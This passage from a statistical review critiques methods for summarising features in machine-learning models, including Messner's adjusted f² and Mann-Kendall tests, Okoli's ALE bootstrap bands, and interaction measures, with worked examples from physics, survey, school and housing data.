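where R² is again the share of the outcome's variance that the model explains. Cohen's cutoffs for the behavioral sciences put the start of a small effect at 0.02, of a medium effect at 0.15 and of a large effect at 0.35. Anything under 0.02 counts as trivial.

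The direct way to get the second R² is to retrain the model without the feature. Messner avoids this because training a network is slow and its random starting weights make the results vary. The framework shuffles the feature instead:

1. Standardize the outcome to a variance of 1, so that R² is 1 minus the average squared error.
2. Shuffle the feature, recompute the error, repeat this (50 times in Messner's examples) and average the results.
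3. Calculate f² from the errors before and after shuffling.
4. Shuffle all the features and calculate a baseline f² in the same way.
5. Multiply the feature's f² by the whole model's f², which is R²/(1 − R²), and divide by the baseline f².

Suppose a model has an average squared error of 0.40 and an R² of 0.60. Shuffling one feature raises the error to 0.50, which gives an f² of 0.10/0.40 = 0.25, a medium effect. Shuffling all the features raises the error to 1.60, which gives a baseline of 1.20/0.40 = 3. The whole model's f² is 0.60/0.40 = 1.5. The feature's adjusted f² is 0.25 × 1.5/3 = 0.125, a small effect.

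The steps reduce to one formula:

adjusted f² = R²/(1 − R²) × (rise in error from shuffling the feature) / (rise in error from shuffling all features).

The adjustment is necessary because shuffling exaggerates importance. For an accurate linear model with independent features, shuffling raises the error twice as much as refitting does, and the adjustment halves that increase so that the two match exactly.

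The adjustment works less well for correlated features because it is the same for every feature. Suppose two features have a correlation of 0.9, and the outcome is the first feature plus noise of equal variance. Dropping the first feature and refitting gives an f² of 0.19, a medium effect. But a model that uses only the first feature loses as much accuracy when that feature is shuffled as when both are, so the feature's adjusted f² is 1.0, a large effect.

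Messner calculates the errors on the training and test data combined, arguing that R² in Cohen's formula refers to the population. But pooling the data doesn't give the population R², because including the training cases tends to make R² too high and therefore f² too large.

### From a curve to a direction

The effect size has no sign, so Messner takes the direction from the feature's ALE curve. The Mann-Kendall test, which hydrologists often use to look for trends over time, compares every pair of points on the curve. Its statistic is

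S = number of pairs where the right-hand point is higher − number of pairs where it is lower.

If S is far enough from zero, Messner calls the effect monotonic, meaning that it runs in one direction across the feature's whole range.

The Theil-Sen slope then shows whether the curve goes up or down. It is the median of the slopes between all pairs of points, so a few unusual points barely change it. Messner gets a confidence interval for the slope by resampling the points on the curve and converts the interval to a p-value.

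A reporting table turns the results into a standard sentence. The size comes from the adjusted f², and the rest of the sentence depends on the two tests:

| Mann-Kendall p-value | Theil-Sen slope | Sentence for a small effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 or less | Negative, p ≤ 0.05 | Small monotonic effect, negative and statistically significant |
| 0.05 or less | Positive, p ≤ 0.05 | Small monotonic effect, positive and statistically significant |
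| Above 0.05 | Not used | Small effect, not monotonic |

With four sizes, there are 12 possible sentences. None means that the data provide no clear evidence of an effect. The closest wording is "trivial", which describes the effect's size in the fitted model, not how certain the effect is.

### A physical law and a happiness survey

Messner's first example uses about 125,000 artificial cases that follow Coulomb's law. The law says that the electrical force between two charged objects is proportional to the product of their charges divided by the square of the distance between them. The material between the objects also weakens the force, and its permittivity measures by how much. Messner trained a network with three hidden layers of 50 units each, which had an R² of about 0.97.

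The second example uses 25,700 German responses to the European Social Survey. The outcome is well-being, the average of two answers on 11-point scales. A network with four hidden layers of 500 units predicted it from 159 inputs with an R² of 0.527. Messner tested four of the inputs. Higher values of the income variable mean more difficulty living on one's income, and higher values of the health variable mean worse health.

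In both examples, Messner ran the tests on 10,000 randomly chosen cases. All eight Mann-Kendall p-values and all eight slope p-values were below 0.001.

| Feature | Adjusted f² | Size | Theil-Sen slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| First charge | 8.210 | Large | 0.0074 |
| Second charge | 8.115 | Large | 0.0078 |
| Separation | 9.629 | Large | −0.0061 |
| Permittivity | 23.166 | Large | −0.0043 |
| Difficulty living on income | 0.116 | Small | −0.0066 |
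| Years of education | 0.004 | Trivial | −0.0015 |
| Poor health | 0.079 | Small | −0.0058 |
| Trust in other people | 0.006 | Trivial | 0.0001 |

The directions in the first example are all correct. The effect sizes are enormous because f² compares a feature's contribution with the variance that the model leaves unexplained, which is only 3%. Coulomb's law has no noise, so that 3% is the network's error. Halving it would roughly double every feature's f² without changing the physics, so Cohen's cutoffs mean little here.

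The four values also sum to 49, while the f² of the whole model is only about 30. The force is a product, so shuffling one feature also makes the others less informative, and the four values count some of the same information more than once.

For the survey, multiplying a variable's f² by 0.473, the share of variance left unexplained, gives the share of the variance in well-being that the variable accounts for. This is about 5.5% for income and about 3.7% for health, but only 0.2% for education and 0.3% for trust. The network has more than 800,000 weights, over 30 per respondent, so some of its R² may come from overfitting, although Messner used several methods to limit this.

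The slopes are probably changes per point on the curve, not per standard deviation of the feature. The income curve covers four standard deviations, and its plot has a vertical axis from −0.60 to 0.40. A slope of −0.0066 per standard deviation would be a total fall of only 0.03, which would look almost flat. If the curve has 101 points, the default in related software from ModelOriented, a slope of −0.0066 per point is a total fall of 0.66, which fits the axis much better. If the slopes are per point, doubling the number of points would halve the slope.

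In the first example, permittivity has the largest effect size but the flattest slope. The force is proportional to 1/permittivity, so as permittivity rises from 1 to 80, nearly all of the fall in force occurs at the low end of the range. The median slope mostly reflects the flat part of the curve, and extending it across the whole range would give only about 6% of the actual fall.

### What the p-value measures

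Suppose an ALE curve has ten points, each higher than the last. All 45 pairs rise, so S is 45. If the points were independent and in random order, S would average zero with a variance of

n(n − 1)(2n + 5)/18,

where n is the number of points, as Butler (2015), in *Mann-Kendall for autocorrelated data*, explains. For ten points the variance is 125. Software usually subtracts 1 from a positive S because S can take only whole-number values, so z = 44/√125 = 3.9 and the p-value is about 0.0001.

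The number of respondents does not appear in this calculation. For a curve that rises all the way, only the number of points matters:

| Points on the curve | S | z | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 2.2 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 45 | 3.9 | 0.0001 |
| 20 | 190 | 6.1 | 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 101 | 5,050 | 14.8 | 10⁻⁴⁹ |

A researcher can therefore get a smaller p-value by drawing the same curve with more points. With the number of points fixed, the curve would have the same p-value whether the model was trained on 100 people or a million.

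In an ordinary regression, the p-value depends on both the effect size and the amount of data. The test statistic for one feature is F = f² × (n − k − 1), where n is now the number of cases and k the number of features. With 500 people and five features, an f² of 0.004, the value for education, gives an F of about 2 and a p-value of 0.16. With 25,700 people and 159 features, the same f² gives an F of about 100 and a p-value far below 0.001. The small associations in Messner's survey may well be real, but the Mann-Kendall p-values don't show that they are.

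*From black box to clear box* (Messner, 2023, the journal version) presents f² as a measure of practical significance that doesn't depend on sample size. That is a good property for an effect size, but the framework's p-value doesn't depend on sample size either, and it should.

The problem is clearest when the model is a linear regression. In James's advertising data, newspaper spending had a coefficient of −0.001 and a p-value of 0.86 once television and radio were in the equation. The ALE curve for newspaper spending would be a straight line with a very slight downward slope. Each point would be lower than the one before, so with ten points the Mann-Kendall p-value would be 0.0001. A column of random numbers would give the same p-value because a fitted slope is almost never exactly zero, so the test's false-positive rate for linear models is close to 100%.

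A neural network can learn a wavy curve from noise, so its false-positive rate may be lower. But networks often learn smooth functions, and a slight tilt in a smooth curve is enough to produce a tiny p-value. Trust may be an example, because if its curve also has 101 points, predicted well-being rises by only about 0.014 standard deviations from the least to the most trusting respondents.

The problem comes from the null hypothesis, which is that the data are independent and randomly ordered, according to *A modified Mann-Kendall trend test for autocorrelated data* (1998). This is a sensible null for yearly river flows, where each year brings a new measurement. But the points on an ALE curve all come from one fitted function, and each is the previous point plus a small change, so they would not be in random order even if the feature were useless.

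### Correcting for neighboring points

Messner knows that neighboring points on the curve are related, and uses a correction that Hamed and Rao introduced in that 1998 paper. Butler describes how it works:

1. Subtract the Theil-Sen line from the data.
2. Rank what remains, and measure how strongly each rank is correlated with the ranks one point away, two points away and so on. These correlations are called autocorrelations, and the distances are called lags.
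3. Use them to estimate how much larger or smaller the variance of S is than it would be for independent points, and adjust z accordingly.

The variance is multiplied by

1 + 2/[n(n − 1)(n − 2)] × Σ (n − i)(n − i − 1)(n − i − 2) × r_i,

where r_i is the autocorrelation at lag i.

Butler tried the correction on 100 simulated values with no trend, where each value was strongly related to the one before. Without the correction, the p-value was 0.00007. The correction multiplied the variance by 3.5, as if there were only 29 independent values, and raised the p-value to 0.03, so the result was still a false positive at the 5% level.

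The number of lags can change the p-value greatly. Messner uses three, but *pyMannKendall* (Hussain and Mahmud, 2019), the package Messner cites for this test, includes every significant lag by default. The package's test cases, which appear in Snyk's *How to use the pymannkendall.hamed_rao_modification_test function in pymannkendall*, include a series with a slight downward tendency. Its p-value is 0.60 with three lags and 0.0001 with all significant lags, probably because long-range negative autocorrelations shrink the estimated variance.

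With three lags, the correction has little effect on a curve that rises all the way. No autocorrelation can exceed 1, so for 101 points the formula multiplies the variance by less than 6.7. This lowers z from 14.8 to no less than 5.7, which keeps the p-value at or below about 10⁻⁸. Even with ten points, z can't fall below 1.98, so the p-value stays under 0.05.

The main problem is that the test doesn't measure how much the fitted curve would change if the researcher surveyed other people. Measuring that requires retraining the model, for example on resampled data. A better correction for autocorrelation wouldn't solve this, because it would still treat the fitted curve as the data.

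The test's null hypothesis is that there is no trend, so a small p-value means only that the curve rises more than it falls, or the reverse. It doesn't show that the curve is monotonic. Suppose a curve with 101 points rises for the first three-quarters of the range and then falls at the same rate. Its z is about 11, and at least 4 after the three-lag correction. The reporting table would list the effect as monotonic and positive, even though the outcome falls over the top quarter of the range.

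### A hypothesis with the wrong sign

Before running the survey analysis, Messner predicted that higher income, more education, better health and more trust would each go with greater well-being. The preprint reports support for all four hypotheses, but in its results more education went with lower well-being.

The slopes for income and health are negative, as expected, because high values of those variables mean financial difficulty and poor health. But education is measured in years completed, so its slope of −0.0015 means that predicted well-being falls slightly as education rises. Messner calls this effect negative but says it supports the hypothesis. Under the framework's rules, the effect is trivial, negative and statistically significant, which contradicts the prediction.

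This looks like a misreading of the sign, and it makes little practical difference because Messner considers the effect too small to matter. The negative slope isn't necessarily surprising, since the model also includes income, health and 156 other inputs. More education could go with greater well-being overall, but slightly lower well-being among people who are alike in those other ways.

### Limits that Messner acknowledges

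Messner writes that Cohen's cutoffs seemed reasonable on the datasets tried so far, but that the adjusted f² needs more testing because shuffling is not equivalent to refitting. The method for turning the Theil-Sen interval into a p-value also needs confirmation. Messner quotes an earlier paper by hydrologists that calls the Mann-Kendall test "best viewed as exploratory". That description is hard to reconcile with using the test to confirm hypotheses.

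The effect size also fails when a model predicts worse than always guessing the outcome's average. The model's R² is then negative, and the adjustment gives a negative f² to any feature whose shuffling raises the error. Messner considers hypothesis tests on such a model pointless, but the procedure doesn't check for a negative R².

When a curve isn't monotonic, Messner recommends going back to the plot and running a change-point analysis to look for places where the curve's behavior shifts. This partly answers Okoli's objection about flattening. However, the advice applies only if the Mann-Kendall test is not significant, so a researcher following the table would not look further at the curve that falls over its top quarter.

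The framework tests features one at a time and does not consider interactions, which Messner leaves for future work. In Coulomb's law, the effect of one charge depends on the other. If the second charge is zero, increasing the first does not change the force, and the larger the second charge is, the more the force changes. Messner reports that each charge has a large, positive, monotonic effect, which is true on average but omits that the force depends on the product of the charges.

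## What does a single number per feature hide?

A single number can show that a feature matters and by how much, but not where along its range it matters or for whom. Features with the same importance can therefore lead to different decisions. A curve for each feature recovers some of this information, but an average curve can still hide a strong effect.

### The flattening argument

Okoli notes that a feature's effect usually varies along its range. An overall score averages the strong and weak parts of the effect, so many different curves can have the same score. Readers may then assume the effect is more uniform than it is. Messner's tests of monotonicity and slope add some detail, but they still reduce a curve to one tendency, such as "increasing". The effect sizes proposed in Okoli's paper have this weakness too, as Okoli admits.

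If the argument is right, researchers who report that an effect is small, positive and significant should also report where along the feature's range the outcome is clearly higher or lower than usual. Okoli considers the shape of the curve more informative than any single number, but still recommends overall scores for quickly finding the most influential features.

Messner also prints the accumulated local effects (ALE) curves next to the numerical results. The curve for income bends slightly, which none of the reported numbers show, and Messner takes the bend to mean that people with high incomes report disproportionately high well-being.

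The average marginal effect, a common summary in economics and medicine, is the average change in a model's prediction when a feature increases slightly. Scholbeck, Casalicchio and colleagues (2022) likewise argue, in *Marginal Effects for Non-Linear Prediction Functions*, that no single average can adequately describe a nonlinear function, and they propose separate averages for groups of cases with similar effects.

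### Four effects with the same importance

An example with a known answer shows what each kind of number misses. Let X be spread evenly between −1 and 1, let the noise have a variance of 1, and let X affect the outcome in one of four ways:

- Line: √3·x.
- U: (3√5/2)·(x² − 1/3).
- Step: −1 if x is negative and +1 if it is positive.
- Interaction: √3·x·Z, where Z is +1 or −1 at random and independent of X. The outcome rises with x in half of the cases and falls in the other half.

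The constants give each effect a variance of exactly 1. For example, X has a variance of 1/3, so √3·x has a variance of 3 × 1/3 = 1. If the model has learned the effect perfectly, the usual measures are:

| Measure | Line | U | Step | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in squared error from refitting | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rise in squared error from shuffling | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Cohen's f² | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
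| Slope of the best straight line | 1.73 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Covariance between x and the outcome | 0.58 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Mean squared gradient | 3 | 15 | undefined | 3 |

Without X, the best prediction is zero in all four cases, because knowing Z alone doesn't help. Refitting without X therefore raises the squared error by the variance of the effect, which is 1. Shuffling X raises it by twice as much, as in earlier examples. The model explains half of the outcome's variance of 2, so f² is (0.5 − 0)/(1 − 0.5) = 1.

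The covariance is the average of x times the effect. It is √3 × 1/3 = 0.58 for the line and 0.5, the average absolute value of x, for the step. It is zero for the U and the interaction because positive and negative products cancel. Dividing the covariance by the variance of X gives the slope.

The U has a gradient of 3√5·x, so its mean squared gradient is 45 × 1/3 = 15. The line and both halves of the interaction have slopes of √3 or −√3, so their mean squared gradient is 3. The step's gradient is undefined at the jump. If the outcome instead climbed from −1 to 1 over a band of width w, the mean squared gradient would be 2/w, which is 20 for a width of 0.1 and 200 for a width of 0.01. The importance would hardly change between those widths.

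With enough data, tests based on refitting or shuffling would detect all four effects, but their results would not show which effect was present. Double machine learning estimates the slope, and the generalised covariance measure is based on the covariance. Both quantities are zero for the U and the interaction, however much data there is. The mean squared gradient is positive for both effects, but it is the same for the interaction as for the line, and five times as large for the U, even though the U and the line matter equally for prediction.

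If the fitted curves matched the true ones, Messner's framework would classify the line and the step as monotonic, and the U and the interaction as not monotonic. All four would be large effects.

The average marginal effect does even worse when it uses the local slope. It is 1.73 for the line and zero for the other three, including the step, which is flat almost everywhere. Scholbeck and colleagues therefore prefer to compare predictions a fixed distance apart, such as at x and x + 0.5. This comparison detects the step for the quarter of cases with x between −0.5 and 0.

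An average slope can also be wrong when the true relationship is a straight line. In *Explaining Machine Learning by Bootstrapping Partial Dependence Functions and Shapley Values*, Cook, Gupton and colleagues (2021) trained boosted trees on 3,000 simulated cases in which one feature had a slope of 1. The average slope of that feature's partial dependence plot (PDP) was 0.62, partly because the trees' predictions leveled off near the ends of the range.

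### An average curve can also hide an effect

A PDP or an ALE curve would distinguish the line, the U and the step, but it would be flat for the interaction. Hiabu, Meyer and Wright (2023), in *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition*, split a fitted function into main effects and interactions so that a feature's PDP is its main effect plus a constant. X has no main effect here, so its PDP is flat. Its ALE curve is flat because the opposite slopes cancel.

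The flattening argument therefore applies to ALE curves as well as to numbers. Interactions don't affect ALE values, which Okoli considers an advantage, but in this example that property hides the entire effect.

Individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves would show the interaction as two sets of crossing lines. A SHAP dependence plot would also show a cross, but with slopes half as steep, because SHAP assigns only half of the interaction to X. Even a scatterplot of the raw data would show a hint of the interaction, since the variance of the outcome grows from 1 in the middle of the range to 4 at either end.

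Calculating an ALE curve produces the information needed to find interactions, but averaging discards it. In *SAILS*, Heiß et al. (2026) analyze the individual changes in prediction before averaging. These changes depend only on the feature's own effect and its interactions, so if they differ between cases with the same value of the feature, the fitted function must contain an interaction. Goldstein and colleagues plot the standard deviation of the slopes at each value of the feature. In the example, this standard deviation would be 1.73 everywhere for the interaction and zero for the line and the U.

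### In defense of single numbers

One defense is that a summary and a plot serve different purposes. *Consumption Stimulus with Digital Coupons* (2025) draws this distinction in a study of 3,787 people in Beijing who received food delivery coupons and a matched comparison group. An average effect is the right summary for judging whether the coupons raised spending overall. But the best way to target future coupons depends on how the effect varies between customers, so the study also estimates that variation with a causal forest, a random forest designed for treatment effects.

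This defense works if researchers say which question they are using the number to answer. It works less well for slopes, because "0.8 points per gram of salt" sounds like a prediction for any person at any level of salt intake. An importance score is less likely to mislead in this way, since it doesn't appear to describe the effect of a change.

The shape of a relationship doesn't matter if the claim is only that the relationship exists and the test can detect any relationship, as tests based on refit importance can. A test of a slope can miss a curved relationship. In a second simulation, Cook and colleagues made the outcome depend on the square of a feature but not on the feature itself. A linear regression with both terms gave a p-value of 0.706 for the feature and a t-statistic of 1,274 for its square. The regression found the relationship only because they had added the squared term,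 whereas the boosted trees learned the U shape without it.

A test that can detect an effect of any shape usually has less power against a straight line than a test designed for one. In the earlier example, comparing losses on separate halves of the data missed a real effect about half the time. If that effect were a straight line, the ordinary test of a slope would have a t-statistic of about 22. A researcher with good reason to expect a line therefore loses a lot of power by not testing for one.

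The stronger argument for a single number per feature is that researchers need it to decide which features to plot. Messner's survey model has 159 inputs, which would mean 159 curves and 12,561 plots of pairs. Nobody can examine that many plots carefully, and anyone who tried would find some striking patterns that were only noise.

However, the choice of number determines which features anyone will look at. Ranking by slope would discard the U-shaped effect and the interaction before anyone had plotted them. Ranking by the size of the ALE curve, as Okoli suggests, would keep the U-shaped effect but discard the interaction. Ranking by refit importance would keep both, but could discard a feature that has a near-duplicate.

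### Testing the shape itself

A null hypothesis can also be about shape. For example, a researcher could test whether X has a straight-line effect by comparing two models. In one, X has a single slope and the other features can have any effect. In the other, all the features can have any effect. Another comparison could test for interactions, using a first model in which X can have any curve but cannot interact with other features. For the four effects, the best possible models would differ in squared error by these amounts:

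| Restriction on X | Line | U | Step | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single slope | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Any curve, but no interactions | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The best line through the step captures 1.5² × 1/3 = 0.75 of its variance, which leaves 0.25. The two numbers together distinguish all four effects in this example, but they don't identify a shape in general, because a smooth bend could also have a value of 0.25. When the true difference is zero, the tests have the same problem as refit importance, so they need a remedy such as scoring the two models on separate data.

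Friedman and Popescu (2008), in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles*, developed the best-known measure of interaction, the H-statistic. For two features,

H² = Σ (F_jk − F_j − F_k)² / Σ F_jk²,

where F_j and F_k are the PDPs of the two features, F_jk is the PDP for both together, and all three are shifted to average zero. H² is the share of the pair's joint effect that two separate curves can't reproduce. It is 1 for X and Z in the interaction example, where both separate curves are flat, and zero if two features don't interact. A second version measures how much one feature interacts with all the others combined, so a researcher can find the features that interact with anything before checking individual pairs.

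Because H² is a share, it can be large for an interaction that hardly affects the predictions. If the interaction in the example were a hundredth as strong, H² would still be 1. When the size of the interaction matters, Friedman and Popescu suggest dividing instead by the variation in the whole model's predictions.

H is also rarely zero, because flexible models learn some interactions from noise. Friedman and Popescu retrain the model on artificial datasets without interactions and recalculate H to find out how large H would be by chance. They create these datasets much as Goldstein and colleagues later created the decoys for their lineup.

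Friedman and Popescu tried this on 5,000 simulated cases with 100 features, eight of which mattered. Three features interacted with one another, two others interacted as a pair, one had a hump-shaped effect and two had straight-line effects. For the five interacting features, H was clearly higher than on ten artificial datasets, but for the other three it was not. Ten datasets can't give a p-value below 1/11 (about 0.09), so Friedman and Popescu judged the results by how many standard deviations H was above its average on the artificial data.

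The simulation also shows how much accuracy a simpler model can lose. The relative error in estimating the true function was 0.58 for a model with only straight lines, 0.43 for one with a curve for each feature, and 0.18 for one with interactions. A straight line captures only about 6% of the variance of the hump, yet the most important term in the full model was a rule for whether the feature with the hump was in the middle of its range.

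Correlated features are a harder problem because they can make H indicate an interaction that doesn't exist in the population. If x1 and x2 are nearly equal, x1² and x1·x2 are too, so a model can fit a U-shaped effect of one feature as an interaction between the two and predict just as accurately. Friedman and Popescu reduce this problem by favoring features already used in the same branch of a tree, as long as accuracy doesn't suffer. This works only for models built from trees.

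### Measuring how complicated a curve is

Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl (2019), in *Quantifying Model Complexity via Functional Decomposition for Better Post-Hoc Interpretability*, measure how far a curve is from a straight line. They approximate a feature's ALE curve with straight segments, adding segments until these explain at least 95% of the curve's variance. They then make segments flat wherever the approximation stays good enough. The main effect complexity is

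number of segments + number of segments that aren't flat − 1.

A straight line scores 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. The U in the example needs three segments, one of which can be flat, so it scores 3 + 2 − 1 = 4. But the step needs two flat segments and scores 2 + 0 − 1 = 1, the same as the line. The measure counts the numbers needed to describe a curve, so curves with different shapes can get the same score.

Molnar and colleagues also suggest reporting the segments themselves, which is more informative. "−1 below zero and +1 above it" describes the step completely and fits in a table.

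They measure interaction strength as the share of the variance in a model's predictions that the sum of its ALE curves does not reproduce. This share is 0 for the line, the U and the step, and 1 for the interaction. Okoli objects that the measure describes the whole model and does not show which features interact.

For random forests, interaction strength was 0.06 on bicycle rentals, 0.10 on Boston house values, 0.25 on superconductors and 0.30 on abalone, a shellfish. One curve per feature therefore described the forest well for bicycle rentals but missed almost a third of the variation for abalone.

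Sometimes a researcher can avoid the problem by choosing a simpler model. On the abalone data, a support vector machine was as accurate as the forest, but its average main effect complexity was 1.0 and its interaction strength was 0.12, so a single slope per feature describes it fairly well. On 4,870 white wines, however, the most accurate model had an average error of 0.41 points, a complexity of 4.2 and an interaction strength of 0.64. The best model with a complexity of 1 was considerably less accurate, with an error of 0.58.

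*Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (Zhu and Apley, 2025) gives each feature a main-effect score, which ignores interactions, and a total-effect score, which includes them. Both scores would be 1 for the line, the U and the step. For the interaction, the main-effect score would be zero and the total-effect score positive. A large gap between the scores is a sign that an average curve does not fully describe a feature's effect. But Zhu and Apley treat the fitted function as fixed, so a gap may reflect interactions that the model learned from noise.

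### When the shape changes a decision

Someone deciding whether to measure X doesn't need to know the shape of the relationship, because leaving X out raises the squared error by 1 in all four cases. The shape matters to someone who can set X, such as a doctor choosing a dose. Suppose the effects are causal and a higher outcome is better. The best dose is the highest one for the line and either extreme for the U. For the step, any dose above zero works equally well, so a doctor worried about side effects would choose one just above zero. For the interaction, half the patients need the highest dose and the other half the lowest. A doctor who knew only that the slope was zero might conclude the dose didn't matter.

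Cook and colleagues give a real example from 2,874 house sales in Ames, Iowa. In a linear regression of the logarithm of price, the age of the house had a coefficient of −0.073 with a standard error of 0.009. This is apparently the change per standard deviation of age, a drop of about 7% in price. The PDPs of a random forest and of boosted trees fell steeply for about the first 30 years and much more slowly after that. The single coefficient would give the same estimated percentage loss over the next decade for a new house and a 60-year-old one, which would probably be too low for the new house and too high for the old one.

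Lot size had a coefficient of only 0.018. In the flexible models, it appeared to have a strong effect for lots up to about 10,000 square feet, and in the support vector machine the effect was indistinguishable from zero above about 15,000. The small coefficient therefore averages a substantial effect on small lots with little or none on large ones. An owner with a small lot could easily underestimate how much buying some of the neighbor's land would add to the property's price.

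The curves barely improved the predictions. In cross-validation, the linear regression explained 83.7% of the variance, while the forest, the boosted trees and the support vector machine explained between 83.9% and 84.2%. A neural network did worse, at 80.8%. A curve that matters for individual houses may therefore make almost no difference to overall accuracy, and a researcher who chose models by accuracy alone would have little reason to replace the linear regression.

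The shape of the age effect also differed between the models. In the support vector machine, price fell steadily for about 50 years and began to rise with age after 100. In the neural network, the effect of age weakened gradually and was indistinguishable from zero after about 80 years. Cook and colleagues note that earlier research had found a nonlinear effect of age on house prices, which makes the general finding more credible. The rise after 100 years is much less certain, because only one model clearly showed it.

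## Can uncertainty be attached to the curve itself?

A researcher can put an uncertainty band around the curve by retraining the model on resampled data, redrawing the curve each time and shading the range that covers most of the curves. For a few kinds of model, theory gives a band without resampling. But most published bands are valid only at each point separately, not for the whole curve, and some leave out the variation that comes from training.

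### Resampling an ALE curve

Okoli objects that single numbers obscure the shape of curved effects, and proposes testing the curve itself. The method starts with the bootstrap, which creates a new dataset of the original size by drawing rows at random with replacement, so that some rows appear several times and others not at all. Recalculating the accumulated local effects (ALE) curve on 100 such datasets shows how much it varies.

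The intervals of an ALE curve usually come from the data, so they would differ between bootstrap samples and the curves would not line up. Okoli therefore sets the intervals once, using the full dataset, and keeps them for every bootstrap sample. Each interval then has 100 ALE values, and the middle 95% of them form its confidence interval.

The simplest version resamples the data but keeps the fitted model. Okoli considers this enough for a large dataset if cross-validation has already shown that the model predicts well. When a dataset is too small to split, as most with fewer than 2,000 rows probably are, Okoli insists on retraining the model for every sample. But cross-validation is a weak reason for not retraining, because it measures how well a model predicts, not how much its curves would change with other training data.

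### A band for negligible effects

Even a useless feature has a slightly wavy curve. Okoli uses random numbers to decide how much waviness to ignore:

1. Add a column of random numbers to the data and retrain the model.
2. Calculate that column's ALE curve.
3. Repeat this with 1,000 different columns.
4. Draw a band around the median outcome, wide enough to contain the whole curve for 95% of the columns.

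A stretch of a real feature's curve counts as an effect only if its confidence interval lies entirely above or entirely below the band. Effects must therefore be both statistically clear and larger than those random numbers usually produce.

Two measures summarize each curve. If ALE_k is the height of the curve in interval k, with zero as the middle, and n_k is the number of cases there, then

ALED = Σ n_k × |ALE_k| / Σ n_k.

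The ALE deviation, or ALED, is the average distance of the curve from zero. The ALE range, or ALER, runs from the curve's lowest point to its highest. NALED and NALER are versions of these measures that convert heights to percentiles of the outcome. If 20% of all cases lie between the median and 1.5 points above it, a height of 1.5 becomes 20. The p-value of each measure is the share of random columns with a more extreme value.

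### Mathematics scores in 160 schools

Okoli's main example uses average mathematics scores in 160 American schools. The scores range from 4.2 to 19.7, with a median of 12.9. Okoli used a generalized additive model, which fits a smooth curve for each numeric feature and adds the curves together, then gave it a column of pure noise and retrained it on 100 bootstrap samples.

| | Socioeconomic status | Public or Catholic | Pure noise |
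|---|---|---|---|
| ALED (95% interval) | 1.06 (0.61 to 1.45) | 0.38 (0.02 to 0.97) | 0.36 (0.11 to 0.58) |
| p-value of ALED | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| NALED | 12.7 | 5.0 | 4.8 |
| p-value of NALED | 0.000 | 0.004 | 0.010 |
| ALER | −6.8 to 2.6 | −0.34 to 0.42 | −1.37 to 1.55 |
| Where the interval clears the band | Near both ends | Nowhere | Nowhere |

The published intervals imply that the band runs from about 12.2 to 13.6 points. The ten schools with the lowest socioeconomic status are clearly below it, and a group of six near the top is clearly above it. A long stretch in between, containing 127 schools (79% of the total), overlaps the band. The three schools with the highest status also overlap it, because the intervals are very wide where there are so few schools.

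The overlap for 79% of schools does not mean that socioeconomic status makes no difference among them. Over that stretch the curve rises from 11.3 to 14.3, about twice the width of the band. The method tests whether schools at one level of status differ from the median, not whether the curve slopes. Any rising curve has to cross the band somewhere, so even a straight line known exactly would have an overlapping stretch. The intervals at statuses of −0.59 (10.3 to 12.2) and 0.57 (13.3 to 15.2) both overlap the band, but they are well apart from each other.

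### Why pure noise got a p-value of zero

The summary measures wrongly showed the noise column as significant. Its ALED had a p-value of 0.000 and its NALED a p-value of 0.010, although its curve overlapped the band for all 160 schools. The difference between public and Catholic schools had almost the same ALED as the noise column and the same p-value, but it was not significant in the model's ordinary coefficient table (−0.69, 95% interval from −2.0 to 0.4).

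The interval for ALED doesn't help, because ALED is an average of absolute values and cannot be negative. Its interval will therefore exclude zero for almost any feature, including noise.

Okoli chose this noise column because it showed some interesting points, so it may not be typical. But trying a handful of columns would rarely turn up a p-value this small if the p-values were valid. The code that calculates them, in an earlier version of the ale package's *R/stats.R*, suggests several reasons why they are not:

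- By default, the code adds each random column to the model as a plain term. In a generalized additive model, that allows only a straight line. The noise column in the school model had a smooth curve with an average of 6.8 effective parameters, and a curve with 6.8 parameters fitted to noise is typically √6.8 = 2.6 times as tall as a line.
- The noise column's ALED is an average over 100 retrained models, while each random column's comes from one model. Retraining on resampled data adds noise, which absolute values don't cancel. If it doubles the variance, the curves become another 1.4 times as tall.
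- A comment in the code warns that p-values "will be too liberal" if the random columns' curves come from training data. The next command uses the training data.
- The p-value lacks the "+1" correction, so it can be exactly zero.

If the school example used these defaults, the noise column's curve could easily have been three or four times as tall as the curves it had to exceed.

There would be another problem even if the code treated every column alike. The random columns are independent of the real features, but a useless real feature may be correlated with the others. In a linear model, a correlation of 0.9 with another feature multiplies the standard error of a slope by 1/√(1 − 0.81), or about 2.3. If the cutoff were set to let through 5% of random columns, a useless feature with that correlation would pass about 39% of the time.

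In the current version of the ale package, the ALEpDist function creates the random columns, again retraining the model 1,000 times by default. The documentation's example bootstraps the real features' curves but does not request bootstrapping for the random columns, so at least one of the mismatches may remain. Until someone measures the false-positive rate, the p-values for ALED and NALED are not good evidence that a feature matters. A researcher could check the p-values by adding several noise columns and treating each one exactly like a real feature.

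Comparing the intervals with the band gave the right answer for the noise column, because the interval was wide enough to reach the band everywhere, but one column is not enough to establish an error rate for that method either.

### Where the variation comes from

Molnar and colleagues separate three reasons why a partial dependence plot (PDP) can differ from the true curve. The learning procedure may be biased, meaning that it tends to get the shape wrong whatever sample it is trained on. There is also learner variance, because a different training sample would produce a different model. Finally, the plot averages predictions over a limited number of cases, which adds Monte Carlo error.

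An interval for a fixed model includes only the Monte Carlo error. Suppose a forest's predicted risk of heart disease at age 55 has a standard deviation of 0.3 across 367 test patients. The standard error of the average is then 0.3/√367 = 0.016. In the heart data from earlier sections, the curve for age had a small bump around 55. A narrow interval of this kind could show that this forest has the bump, but not that a forest trained on other patients would have it.

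Molnar and colleagues include learner variance by training the model 15 times, averaging the 15 curves and calculating an interval from their spread. They tested this on simulated data with linear models, single trees and random forests, using 100 or 1,000 cases and 10,000 repeats. The correction in the table is Nadeau and Bengio's adjustment for training sets that share cases.

| Source of the 15 training sets | Correction | Coverage of 95% intervals |
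|---|---|---|
| New data each time | Not needed | 95% |
| Bootstrap samples of one dataset | No | 38–59% |
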